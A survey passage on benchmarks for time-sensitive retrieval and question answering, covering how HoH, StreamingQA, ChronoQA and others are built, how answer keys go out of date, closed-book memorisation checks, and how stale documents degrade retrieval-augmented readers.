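Many facts in text do not fit a database relation. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, called snapshots, and comparing two snapshots shows which sentences editors have changed. TemporalWiki (2022) and EvolvingQA (2024) automated this comparison, and GrowOVER (2024) added a check on whether earlier questions were still valid. According to Ouyang and colleagues, none of these three benchmarks labels outdated answers. Their own benchmark, HoH, labels them, so it can measure the harm from stale evidence.

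HoH's pipeline takes almost every article in two consecutive monthly snapshots and works as follows:

1. A program splits both versions of an article into sentences and finds the pairs that differ. In the article on the Master of the Horse, a British royal office, the snapshot of 1 June 2024 named Lord de Mauley as the current holder. The snapshot of 1 July named Lord Ashton of Hyde.
2. A filter compares each pair character by character. It discards spelling corrections, pronouns that became names, common substitutions such as "United States" for "USA", and sentences that only gained or only lost text.
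3. The program merges each remaining pair into one sentence, underlines the added tokens and strikes through the deleted ones. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.
4. A small classifier reads the marked sentence and decides whether a fact has changed.
5. Llama 3.1 70B receives both sentences with some of the surrounding article. It writes one question that they answer differently, here "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", and a short answer from each. The question may not mention a date. The model also reviews the result, and the program discards a pair after three failed attempts.
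6. If a later snapshot changes the same sentence again, the model answers the existing question from the new text. The previous answer joins a chain of superseded answers, each with its evidence and date.

Most changed sentences never become questions. Between June and November 2024, the numbers fell at each stage:

| Stage | Sentence pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Sentence comparison | 3,708,543 |
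| Character filter | 943,142 |
| Classifier | 133,973 |
| Question writing and review | 101,253 |

The final pairs produced 96,124 questions and 5,129 new answers to existing questions. About 96% of the questions have only one superseded answer, while 66 questions have five.

The early stages save money because the large model has to read only about one in 28 of the changed pairs. The classifier is a version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small language model. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of about 2,000 sentence pairs labelled by three people. It classified 96.8% of the rest, which were kept for testing, correctly.

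Only about a fifth of the labelled pairs contained a factual change, so a program that rejected every pair would have scored about 80%. The earlier methods scored lower. EvolvingQA's comparison scored 20.9% because it treats every changed sentence as a changed fact. GrowOVER's method, which measures how similar the two sentences are in meaning, scored 41.3%. Similarity is a poor guide because replacing one name can change a fact while leaving the rest of the sentence intact.

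Ouyang and colleagues also had people check 500 finished questions. The checkers judged 99.2% of the answers accurate and 98.4% of the questions clear and complete. Accurate here means that the answer matches Wikipedia, which can be wrong.

### Rules that differ by one clause

Most changes in HoH replace one name or number with another, and the new value applies to everyone. An amendment to a regulation may instead change one clause and leave the old rule in force for some people. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimelyQABench to test a retriever on such documents.

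Llama 3.3 70B wrote the documents, questions and answers in Korean, so the regulations are not real. The documents cover laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, with 3,000 questions for each type. The model wrote several dated versions of each policy, keeping most of the text and changing selected clauses. For example, one version might allow refunds within 30 days of purchase and the next only within 14. Each question has its own date and a list of the documents needed to answer it.

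Some questions require an older rule. If students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation requirements, a question asked today about a student who enrolled in 2020 still requires the old version. Other questions concern temporary rules, such as pass/fail grading during the pandemic. A document can therefore be stale for one student and valid for another, and one expired clause does not make the whole document stale.

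The versions are hard to tell apart by meaning. Nam and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how similar the candidate documents were. Average similarity ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 across the four subjects, compared with 0.35 for StreamingQA, a benchmark made from news.

Writing the documents gives the designers full control over when each clause applies, so they don't depend on volunteers or editors. But the same model wrote the rules and the answers, and it may have produced simpler or less consistent amendments than real lawyers would. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B checked every question, and the researchers kept those on which all three agreed. Two human annotators, both from the research group, checked only 50 of the 12,000 questions.

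### Dated news

News archives cover events that may never appear in a database, and every article has a publication date. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) used about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020. A program first picked an article and then a date in 2020 on which someone might ask about it. That date fell within 30 days of publication for questions about recent news, but questions about the past could use articles up to 13 years old.

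People wrote 8,758 of the test questions, and Gopher, a DeepMind language model, generated another 27,620. Gopher received an article and an answer taken from it, which could be a name, date or phrase, and wrote a question to match. If a generated question concerned the past and did not mention a time, a program added one. The program chose at random between an explicit time, such as "in May 2017", and a relative one, such as "3 months ago", which it calculated from the two dates.

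Several filters removed bad questions. Gopher had to recover the intended answer from the article, and the answer had to appear in Google's top ten results for the question. Three annotators then had to agree that the question was factual and unambiguous. The Google filter removes questions with wrong answers, but it also favours questions that search engines handle well. SealQA instead selects questions that search engines handle poorly.

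Because the program chose the type of time expression at random, the scores allow a fairly clean comparison between types. Liška and colleagues used Fusion-in-Decoder, a 2020 design whose reader combines many retrieved passages, here 64. It scored 46.9 F1 on questions with an explicit month and year, and 35.9 on those with a relative expression. "13 years ago" shares no words with an article from 2007, so a system has to work out the year before it can search for the article.

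The dates also let the researchers add news to the corpus in the order it appeared. On generated questions about recent events, the same system scored 34.1 when its corpus ended one quarter too early and 56.5 once the missing articles were added. Training the reader on those articles as well helped much less, raising the score only to 58.2.

*A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoQA, a set of 5,176 questions built from Chinese news published between January 2019 and August 2024. GPT-4o mini condensed the articles into 294,696 short paragraphs of dated facts. GPT-4o then wrote questions from single paragraphs, and the researchers combined some of these into questions that need several documents to answer.

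In ChronoQA, 2,000 questions use an explicit date and 3,176 an implicit one, which the system must work out from an event or from the day of the question. One question asks what Mike Pence did on the opening day of the Beijing Winter Olympics, so the system has to find the date of the opening before it can look for news about Pence. Chen and colleagues also count expressions such as "July of last year" as implicit, although StreamingQA would call them relative. Each question includes a reference date that determines which year "last year" means.

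Filtering by date made the search worse. An ordinary search found 54.6% of the needed passages among its first five results, while one with a date filter found 49.0%. The drop was largest on questions that need several documents, from 26.9% to 15.5%. A filter can remove the right passage if it uses the wrong date for an implicit reference or applies one date to two events. Splitting each question into simpler ones raised the overall share to 61.9%.

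### What each method misses

The benchmarks differ in what their dates mark and in whether they identify superseded answers:

| Benchmark | Test questions | What the date marks | Superseded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA | 50,310 | Start and end of the fact | In the record |
| PAT-Questions | 6,172 | Start and end of the fact | In the record |
| HoH | 96,124 | Snapshot that contains the text | Labelled |
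| TimelyQABench | 12,000 | Document version and validity of the clause | In earlier versions |
| StreamingQA | 36,378 | Publication of the article | Not labelled |
| ChronoQA | 5,176 | Event or reference date | Not labelled |

An edit can come long after the change it reports. HoH includes a question about median income in Otago, a region of New Zealand, with $39,100 as the current answer and $30,000 as the outdated one. The new figure first appears in the snapshot of 1 November 2024, a month after the snapshot with the old figure. Incomes are very unlikely to have risen by 30% in a month, so an editor probably replaced an old statistic with a newer one. The question is what the median income "was", with no year given, so each answer may be right for a different year.

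A more serious error can occur when an editor corrects a mistake. The old and new sentences contradict each other just as they would after a real change, and the HoH pipeline doesn't check for this. It may then list the mistake as an outdated answer even though it was never true.

News dates can mislead in a similar way. A ChronoQA question asks, "On October 13, 2020, which team won the NBA Finals?" The Los Angeles Lakers had won the title on 11 October, so the date probably came from a later news report. A system that searched for the exact day the Finals ended could miss the passage that the answer key requires.

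Templates can produce questions that nobody would ask. PAT-Questions includes "Who is the chief executive officer of the current employer of Ken Murphy?" Murphy runs the supermarket chain Tesco, so the answer is Ken Murphy. Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 gave the right answer without any documents, perhaps by copying the name from the question. The time expressions that StreamingQA adds don't always fit the question, as in "Which hospital is Jamie Cooper receiving treatment at 13 years ago?"

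Repeated wording can also make a method look better than it is. In Murshed's tests, a simple name-matching method for recognising new versions of a stored fact ranked the current version first for 97% of questions. When later statements used a short form of the name, as ordinary writing does, that share fell to 17%.

Language models write more varied questions, but those questions can lack necessary context. StreamingQA includes a generated question about which player scored for St Mirren, a Scottish football club, in November 2008. The listed answer is Franco Miranda, but a club usually plays several matches in a month, so other players may also have scored. HoH includes a question about the match after which Wikipedia last updated the appearances and goals of Jamaica's footballers. The answer changes often, but it concerns the article's upkeep more than anything a user would want to know.

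Each method also misses some kinds of facts. Half of TempLAMA's queries concern a person's team, employer or position, and PAT-Questions builds its single-hop questions from almost the same nine relations. HoH covers more subjects, but its filter discards sentences that only gained text, so it can miss a change that an editor recorded by adding "until 2024". It also misses changes that are reversed between its monthly snapshots. News provides poor coverage of slow changes in obscure organisations, though it covers sudden events well.

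The news benchmarks' lack of labels for superseded answers matters most when testing for stale evidence. If a system is asked how many seasons a television series has and gives last year's number, HoH can identify the answer as superseded and count the error separately. StreamingQA and ChronoQA would mark it wrong without distinguishing it from errors such as invented numbers or misread passages. Liška and colleagues illustrated this problem with the number of *Game of Thrones* seasons and left it for future work.

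## Answer keys that go out of date and questions that models have memorised

A time-sensitive benchmark can stop measuring what its designers intended even if nobody changes a question. As facts change, answers in the key become outdated, and a model that gives the current answer is marked wrong. Newer models also learn facts in training that were new when the benchmark came out, so they can answer from memory. A high score then no longer shows that retrieval worked.

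### Right answers marked wrong

FreshQA's maintainers set dates for reviewing its answers, but most benchmarks are not maintained this way. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences for five popular tests of factual accuracy. One of them, SelfAware, was released in 2023 and lists China as the most populous country, though by 2025 the correct answer was India.

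The researchers first had Qwen2.5 14B pick out the time-sensitive questions. The model judged each question three times, and they used the majority judgement. On 150 questions that people also labelled, it found every time-sensitive one and classified 90% of all the questions correctly.

A program then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. It first searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini extracted an answer. If Wikipedia had none, the program split the question into parts and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping once Qwen2.5 14B judged the evidence sufficient. Finally, eight models answered the questions from memory, and a language model judged which answers matched.

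Each question then has three answers: the key's answer y, the current answer y\*, and the model's answer ŷ. Jiang and colleagues define three metrics over the time-sensitive questions:

- Dataset Drift Score = share of questions with y ≠ y\*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share with ŷ = y\* and ŷ ≠ y
- Temporal Alignment Gap = share with ŷ = y\* minus share with ŷ = y

The drift score describes the benchmark alone. The misleading rate counts current answers that the key marks wrong, and a positive gap means that the model agrees with the world more often than with the key. Suppose an evaluator in July 2025 uses a key written in mid-2022:

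| Question | Key | Current answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country? | China | India | India |
| British monarch? | Elizabeth II | Charles III | Charles III |
| Cristiano Ronaldo's club? | Manchester United | Al Nassr | Manchester United |
| Number of UN members? | 193 | 193 | 193 |
| Tallest building? | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Shanghai Tower |

Three of the five keys are outdated, so the drift score is 60%. The model loses points for two correct answers, India and Charles III, so the misleading rate is 40%. It also gains a point for Manchester United, which is an outdated answer. It scores 40% against the key and 60% against the current answers, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

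The eight models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 in its 7B and 14B sizes. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than today's best. The last two columns show the lowest and highest result among them:

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Published drift score | Misleading rate | Alignment gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
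| TriviaQA (2017) | 251 of 11,313 | 37.05% | 9.2–19.9% | −3.6 to +8.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 450 of 3,270 | 63.78% | 7.6–17.1% | −12.4 to +4.9 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 798 of 7,830 | 24.19% | 9.5–24.1% | −4.0 to +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 160 of 817 | 36.88% | 8.1–23.1% | −7.5 to +15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 276 of 2,475 | 28.26% | 10.5–22.5% | +1.4 to +15.9 |

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably copying errors. Both equal Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy against the current answers to two decimals, and neither fits the other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of the questions, including 17.1% where it did not match the key, so it matched both on 60.7%. When a response matches both, the key isn't outdated, so BoolQ's drift score can't be much above 39%. The published score for Natural Questions is too low, because GPT-4o mini matched exactly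 one of the two answers on 35% of the questions, and the key and the current answer must differ on all of those. The other three scores are consistent with the rest of the data to within about a point.

### Models that label and are tested

Some of the remaining drift comes from errors by the search program. People checked 105 of its answers and judged 89.5% correct. A wrong "current" answer will usually disagree with a key that is still right, and so count as drift. If such errors were spread evenly, they would account for about 8 of SelfAware's 28 points. The program could also have understated drift by missing some changes, because the prompt instructed Qwen2.5 14B to accept evidence that was not the most recent.

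Two of the tested models also helped to produce the current answers. GPT-4o mini had the highest misleading rate on four benchmarks and Qwen2.5 14B on the fifth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that outdated keys penalise newer models more because those models have more recent knowledge. That may be true, but if GPT-4o mini made the same mistake as searcher and as test-taker, the mistake would also be counted as an up-to-date answer. A fairer design would use separate models for the two roles, or have people check each case where the key and the search result differ.

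Outdated answer keys have a modest effect on scores for general benchmarks. Only 2% to 20% of the questions were time-sensitive, so GPT-4o mini's misleading rates account for as little as 0.4 points of its total score on TriviaQA and as much as 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. The effect can be larger on a benchmark made up entirely of changing facts, because it has no stable questions to dilute the error.

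BoolQ also provides a small test of stale evidence, because each of its yes-or-no questions comes with a Wikipedia passage. Adding the passages changed GPT-4o mini's alignment gap from +4.4 to −14.9 points, and seven of the eight models moved toward the old key. Some of that shift is expected, since the key's answers came from the same passages.

### A key that recomputes itself

Answers to financial questions can go out of date overnight. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores a small program with each question instead of an answer. For a question about a share's latest closing price, the program requests the price from a professional data service and extracts one number. The question's wording never changes, and a daily job reruns the program and saves a dated answer key without a person or language model deciding the answer.

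The answers to 76 of 109 questions changed at least once between 14 and 16 September 2026. The answer key from 14 September was wrong for 66 questions on the 15th, and the key from the 15th was wrong for 68 on the 16th. Four answers from the 14th were wrong on the 15th but acceptable again on the 16th.

With ordinary web search, six models scored between 70.9% and 76.7%, including 76.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 74.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Failures came more often from finding a number with a slightly different definition or date, such as a day without trades instead of the last day a share traded, than from too little searching, which was rarely the cause.

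The method needs a structured data source, which most subjects lack. Here the source is also proprietary, so other researchers can check the saved keys but can't rerun the programs without access to it. The Wikidata queries behind PAT-Questions are open to anyone.

### The closed-book check

Even with an up-to-date answer key, a benchmark is a poor test of retrieval if the model has memorised the answers. Running the model without retrieval (a closed-book run) detects this. If a system scores 80% with retrieval and 70% without it, most of the questions don't test retrieval.

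*NeoQA* applies this check to RealTime QA's weekly news quizzes, extended to September 2024. GPT-4 Turbo answered 2,208 of the multiple-choice questions from memory. Its accuracy was higher on older questions and dropped sharply for quizzes from around March 2023, although OpenAI gave December 2023 as the end of its training data. A stated cutoff is therefore not a reliable way to tell which questions a model has yet to learn. The questions changed each week, so difficulty may explain part of the decline. On news it could not have seen, the model still beat the 25% expected from guessing, probably by eliminating implausible options.

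Recent models can answer many more questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book results on BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions designed to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This way of counting is generous, but a model without search should score close to zero on a web search benchmark.

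The same researchers had people write 335 new questions, each requiring an obscure fact from the preceding 90 days. All the models they tested scored below 2% without tools. With search, their scores were 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking changed:

| Model, with search | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
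| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of those in the new set, so harder questions probably do not explain the whole drop. The new set excludes facts that might change within 90 days, so its answers are recent but stable, and it does not test how models handle outdated answers.

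Evaluators can also use the closed-book check to filter questions. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, sets aside any question that at least two of three models answer correctly from memory. As with SealQA, this lowers the filtering models' own scores on the remaining questions. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) instead chooses a reader that knows less. It compares search methods on 3,869 questions and has Qwen3 32B write the answers, because Qwen answered only 18.6% of the questions without documents, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek.

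### New questions for $18

Another response to memorisation is to replace the questions as models learn them. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) automates this using Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. GPT-4.1 mini turns each sentence into a small graph of linked facts. A program hides one name in the graph, and the model writes a question whose answer is that name. The cited pages are the evidence. Producing 1,838 questions from 2,000 recent articles took 16 hours and cost about $18. In a manual check of 200 questions, 94.5% had no fault.

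The researchers tested 1,000 of the questions and separated those with evidence from 2024 and from 2025:

| Model | Closed-book, 2024 | Closed-book, 2025 | With retrieval, 2024 | With retrieval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 30.4% | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.0% | 24.1% | 80.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4% | 7.9% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 5.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

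Retrieval added 33 points to GPT-5's score on the 2024 questions and 53 on the 2025 ones, although its scores with retrieval were nearly equal. An evaluator who used only the older questions would underestimate how much the system depends on retrieved documents. The 2025 questions weren't entirely new to GPT-5 either, perhaps because a recent page can report an old fact.

Harder questions seem more likely to be flawed. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three cooperating AI agents to write 800 multi-step questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with web tools and 9.0% without. But when people examined 400 of the questions, only 87.8% passed every check. New questions also make scores hard to compare from one year to the next.

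### News that never happened

A benchmark about fictional events can keep one set of questions without relying on models' ignorance of recent news. *NeoQA* contains 15 invented timelines of ten events each, all written by GPT-4o. For every event, the model wrote an outline of single-sentence facts and invented the people, companies and places involved. A program checked their names against Wikipedia and had GPT-4o replace any that matched. To prevent GPT-4o from retelling a real story under false names, the program also had it propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random.

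GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 news articles, each covering selected facts from one outline. It also wrote questions that require at least two facts. Because the designers know which articles contain each fact, they can remove exactly the evidence a question needs. They discarded 42.5% of the draft questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the intended facts. In a check of 350 test items, the majority view of three people matched the reference answer 94% of the time.

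In one timeline, food blogger Selvia Renek publishes an exposé of a dessert company under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. In a later article, Renek doubts whether a new ethics certificate is robust enough. One question is what the author of the exposé doubted about the certificate. A reader needs the first article to identify the author and the second to find the answer.

Models choose among seven options, one of which is that the question can't be answered. They receive either all the articles published up to the question's date or the same set with a necessary fact removed. Other questions are unanswerable because they contradict the articles or ask for a detail the articles don't contain. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions (a) and unanswerable ones (u), or 2au / (a + u), so a model that never abstains gets zero.

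| Condition | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4 Turbo (499 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked facts, both present | 79.4% | 88% |
| Time between two events, both present | 67.3% | 84% |
| Linked facts, one or both missing | 41.7% | 25.3% |
| Time between events, evidence missing | 62.1% | 58% |
| False premise | 38.6% | 15% |
| Detail not in the articles | 26.7% | 15% |
| Combined score | 53.2 | 42.4 |

Qwen2.5 32B had the best combined score of the seven open models tested. Models did worst when the answer was still present but the link to it was gone, as would happen if the article identifying Renek as the author were missing. In 70% to 91% of their errors in this condition, they chose the original answer as though they had the full evidence. A person might make the same guess, since the remaining article mentions someone who questioned the certificate. That guess counts as a failure because nothing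 in the evidence confirms it.

GPT-4 Turbo could guess some of the answers even though the articles were fictional. Given four options and no articles, it chose correctly on 24.4% of the questions about time spans, which is chance level, but on 53.6% of those about linked facts. The researchers found no obvious clues and suspect that text written by one language model is predictable to another, so even a fictional benchmark needs a closed-book check. Models could also memorise the articles if they enter training data, so the researchers released the benchmark in encrypted form to make that less likely.

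Fiction also removes the conflict that stale evidence creates in practice. A model has no prior beliefs about Selvia Renek for a new article to correct or an old one to overturn. One writer produces all the articles, their quality is known, and the evaluator supplies them directly, so the test involves no search. The test measures whether a reader keeps to the evidence it is given, but not how a whole system handles a changing fact.

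### The live web or a frozen copy

Evaluators who use real facts have to decide whether systems may search the live web or only a saved set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a frozen corpus of 100,195 documents for BrowseComp's questions. Finding and checking the evidence took 14 students more than 400 hours. The researchers kept only 830 of the 1,266 questions because they couldn't find, save or verify suitable pages for the rest, or found other faults with them.

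Fixing the corpus allowed researchers to change one component at a time. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding retriever. *LiveBrowseComp* later removed all the supporting documents from the same corpus, which would be impossible on the live web. Six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search, so searching among unhelpful pages made them miss questions that they could answer from memory.

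Live tests are closer to what users experience, but nobody can repeat them exactly. *LiveSearch* had to omit one day from a comparison because the tool for opening pages had stopped working. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on both remaining days, but 11 of its answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Six of the new errors were on questions whose correct answer had not changed. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites increasingly block automated visitors. To limit such differences, *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends testing all systems within a short period and saving the raw search results for others to replay. *EverydayBench* (2026) describes another control, which keeps a system's answers fixed and rechecks them against the live pages after 20 and 30 days. Any change in the score then comes from the web, apart from errors by the automatic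 judge.

The live web may also contain the answer key. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. A new benchmark has less of this problem at first, but its questions spread as people discuss and copy them.

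The answer key for a frozen corpus stays valid as long as the prompt states the evaluation date. Otherwise, a model trained on data about later events may give a newer answer and be marked wrong. Do and colleagues therefore state in every prompt that the date is 29 September 2025, the date of their Wikipedia copy. This also fixes the meaning of phrases such as "9 months ago" in their questions. Stating the date does not prevent memorisation, which gets worse the longer a corpus stays in use.

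A single snapshot also can't show how a system responds to changing evidence. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing the same system under several declared conditions, which can include the live web and a series of dated snapshots. A series takes more work to build and more space to store than one copy, but an evaluator can repeat the test and see whether an answer changes when the evidence does.

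## Searching a collection that holds old and new versions of a fact

Most real collections keep old documents after newer ones arrive, so a search can return the old version of a fact, the new one or both. Tests of this situation measure which versions the retriever finds and what the reader does with them.

### Why both versions match the question

Suppose a corpus contains the sentences "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and someone asks which team Sagan rides for now. The sentences differ only in the team name, and the question contains neither name. BM25 and embedding search don't represent time, so they score both sentences about equally, and small, incidental differences in wording determine which one ranks first.

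The same is true of rules. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the time limit.

Comparing the two statements with each other doesn't help much either. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements. The average was 0.81 when the second statement contradicted the first and 0.80 when it paraphrased the first. A contradiction can change less of the wording than a paraphrase does, as when a timeout changes from 1800 to 3600 seconds and only one number differs. There were only 22 contradictions and 32 paraphrases, so the gap between the averages means little. The overlap in scores matters more, because even at the strictest threshold tested, only 10 of the 15 pairs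 a program would have accepted as paraphrases were paraphrases.

Chen, Chen and Chen (2026) prove in *DeFuzzRAG* that a rule using only the cosine similarity between two dates can't determine which is earlier. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so 2019 and 2022 get the same score in either order, and the rule must return the same result for both orders. The proof covers only rules that compare the two dates with each other. A system could still compare each date with a third, such as today's, or read the dates as numbers.

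### What a date discount removes

Ouyang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to favour recent documents. HoH includes a search engine over 219,463 documents, made up of current and earlier versions of the Wikipedia articles behind its questions. The engine ranks them with BM25 and can lower a document's score as its age increases. The researchers measured how often at least one current or stale document appeared in the results:

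| Search | Document found | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Current | 87.1% | 95.5% |
| BM25 | Stale | 88.4% | 97.5% |
| BM25 with date discount | Current | 70.2% | 82.9% |
| BM25 with date discount | Stale | 49.5% | 64.6% |

The discount on old documents removed many stale documents from the top five, but it also removed current ones. A current document appeared less often in the top fifty results with the discount than in the top five without it. This is probably because the discount applies to every old document, including articles that are still correct but haven't been edited for months. Recently edited pages on other subjects can then rank above them.

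Better matching by meaning retrieved more current passages and more stale ones. With the embedding model BGE-M3, the top five results included a current passage for 73.1% of questions and a stale one for 55.1%. Adding a reranker raised these shares to 77.5% and 56.8%. The reranker ranked passages about the right subject higher, including stale ones.

*FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for rerankers, includes recent passages that don't answer the question and informative passages that are out of date. A reranker that considers only meaning or only dates will misrank some of them.

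### One stale passage among seven

Ouyang and colleagues then bypassed the search and gave each reader seven passages. In one condition, the reader received a passage with the current answer and six distractors. In the other, a stale passage replaced one of the distractors. The three readers date from 2024, and the table gives their penalised scores, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

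| Seven passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stale passage, most relevant first | 88.0% | 80.9% | 70.2% |
| One stale passage, most relevant first | 63.9% | 49.2% | 33.4% |
| One stale passage, newest first | 75.1% | 32.5% | −2.8% |
| One stale passage, oldest first | 51.2% | 39.9% | 44.0% |

A single stale passage lowered Llama 70B's score by 24 points and the smaller models' scores by 32 and 37. The number of passages stayed the same, so clutter can't explain the drop. Going from two distractors to six had lowered Llama 70B's score by less than one point.

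The order of the passages affected the reader models in opposite ways. Compared with ordering by relevance, putting the newest first raised Llama 70B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen's by 36. Putting the oldest first, as FreshPrompt does, helped Qwen and hurt Llama 70B. Developers therefore can't rely on tests of another model to choose the best order.

These losses occurred even though each prompt gave the current date and the date of every document's last edit, and told the model to prioritise the most current information. Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell current passages from outdated ones. When Llama 70B judged both passages correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it recognised only the current passage as current, it answered 76% correctly, and when it recognised only the old passage as outdated, 52%. Some of this difference may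 arise because questions with confusing passages are probably also harder to answer.

With the search and the reader combined, the penalised scores were 51.7% for Llama 70B, 40.0% for Llama 8B and 29.9% for Qwen. All three gave more wrong answers when the search returned only stale evidence than when it found neither version of the fact. When it found neither, they more often answered "I don't know".

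Old and new documents may be more alike in HoH than they usually are, because HoH's stale documents are earlier versions of the same articles. Outdated web pages come from many sources and differ more in wording.

### The first result and the other four

Murshed built StaleBench to study how search ranks old and new versions of a fact separately from how those versions affect the reader model. It contains 892 facts from TempLAMA that changed between 2010 and 2020, with 468 reserved for testing. Each version of a fact is one sentence, and its year is stored separately. Embedding search returned the stale version first for 53.0% of the test questions and the current version first for 46.4%. BM25 returned the stale version first for 59.2%.

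Two of the benchmark's measures are important here:

- Current@1 is the share of questions for which the first result gives the fact's current value.
- Contamination@5 is the share for which the first five results include both a current and a stale version of the fact.

A low contamination score isn't always good. If the search returns only stale versions, the score is zero because no results contradict each other. Murshed therefore reports the score together with the share of questions for which the current version appears in the top five results.

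The simplest fix is to take the two most similar sentences and put the more recent one first. This raised current@1 from 46.4% to 92.5%. Contamination@5 stayed at 97.4% because reordering kept the same five sentences. The old version usually moved from first place to second, so the reader still received it.

The next table shows what happened when two readers received the top five results without dates. The last two rows show methods that identify the subject of the question and rank the sentences about it by date. One keeps every version in the store, and the other overwrites the old version when a new one arrives.

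| Method | Current@1 | Contamination@5 | Qwen2.5 14B, right answers | GLM-4.6, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Embedding search, reranked by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Subject matching, all versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Subject matching, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

The two subject-matching methods returned the same first sentence for all 468 questions, yet accuracy differed between them by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM. The difference must come from the other four sentences, which included older versions of the same fact under one method and were about different subjects under the other. Murshed built the version that keeps everything as a control, so that the first result would be the same in both.

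Reranking by date improved the ranking but made Qwen's answers much worse, mainly because Qwen tends to follow whatever it reads last, as it also did with two contradictory sentences. The prompt lists the results in order of rank, so reranking by date puts the current sentence first and leaves an old one closer to the question. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five reranked sentences, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%.

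Showing the year beside each sentence almost eliminated the problem. Qwen then scored 98.3% with both subject-matching methods, and GLM scored 95.7% with all versions and 97.2% with old ones overwritten. HoH's readers also had dates but still lost many points, possibly because the date of a page's last edit doesn't show when each statement on it became true, while a year beside a single sentence applies directly to the fact.

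Current@1 is therefore a poor guide to which method will produce the best answers. In 42 comparisons between pairs of methods, the method with the better current@1 score had lower reader accuracy 13 times, compared with 2 times for the method with the better contamination@5 score. Many of these comparisons involve the same few methods, so they aren't independent evidence, but the pair with identical first results clearly shows the problem.

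The average also hides weaker results for the facts that change most. Reranking by date put the current version first for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more. The method reorders only the two most similar sentences, and when a fact has three or more versions, both of those sentences may be old.

### Recognising two statements about one fact

A program can overwrite an old statement only if it recognises that the new one is about the same fact. Murshed compared several ways to do this, first with sentences that always used the subject's full name. In a harder version, only the first sentence about a fact had the full name, and later ones used a short form where one existed, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard. The questions kept the full name. The table gives current@1:

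| How the program matches a new statement | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate match with the same list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List that includes every short form | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| GLM-4.6 chooses among four stored statements | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Perfect matching, from the benchmark's own labels | 97.9% | 82.7% |

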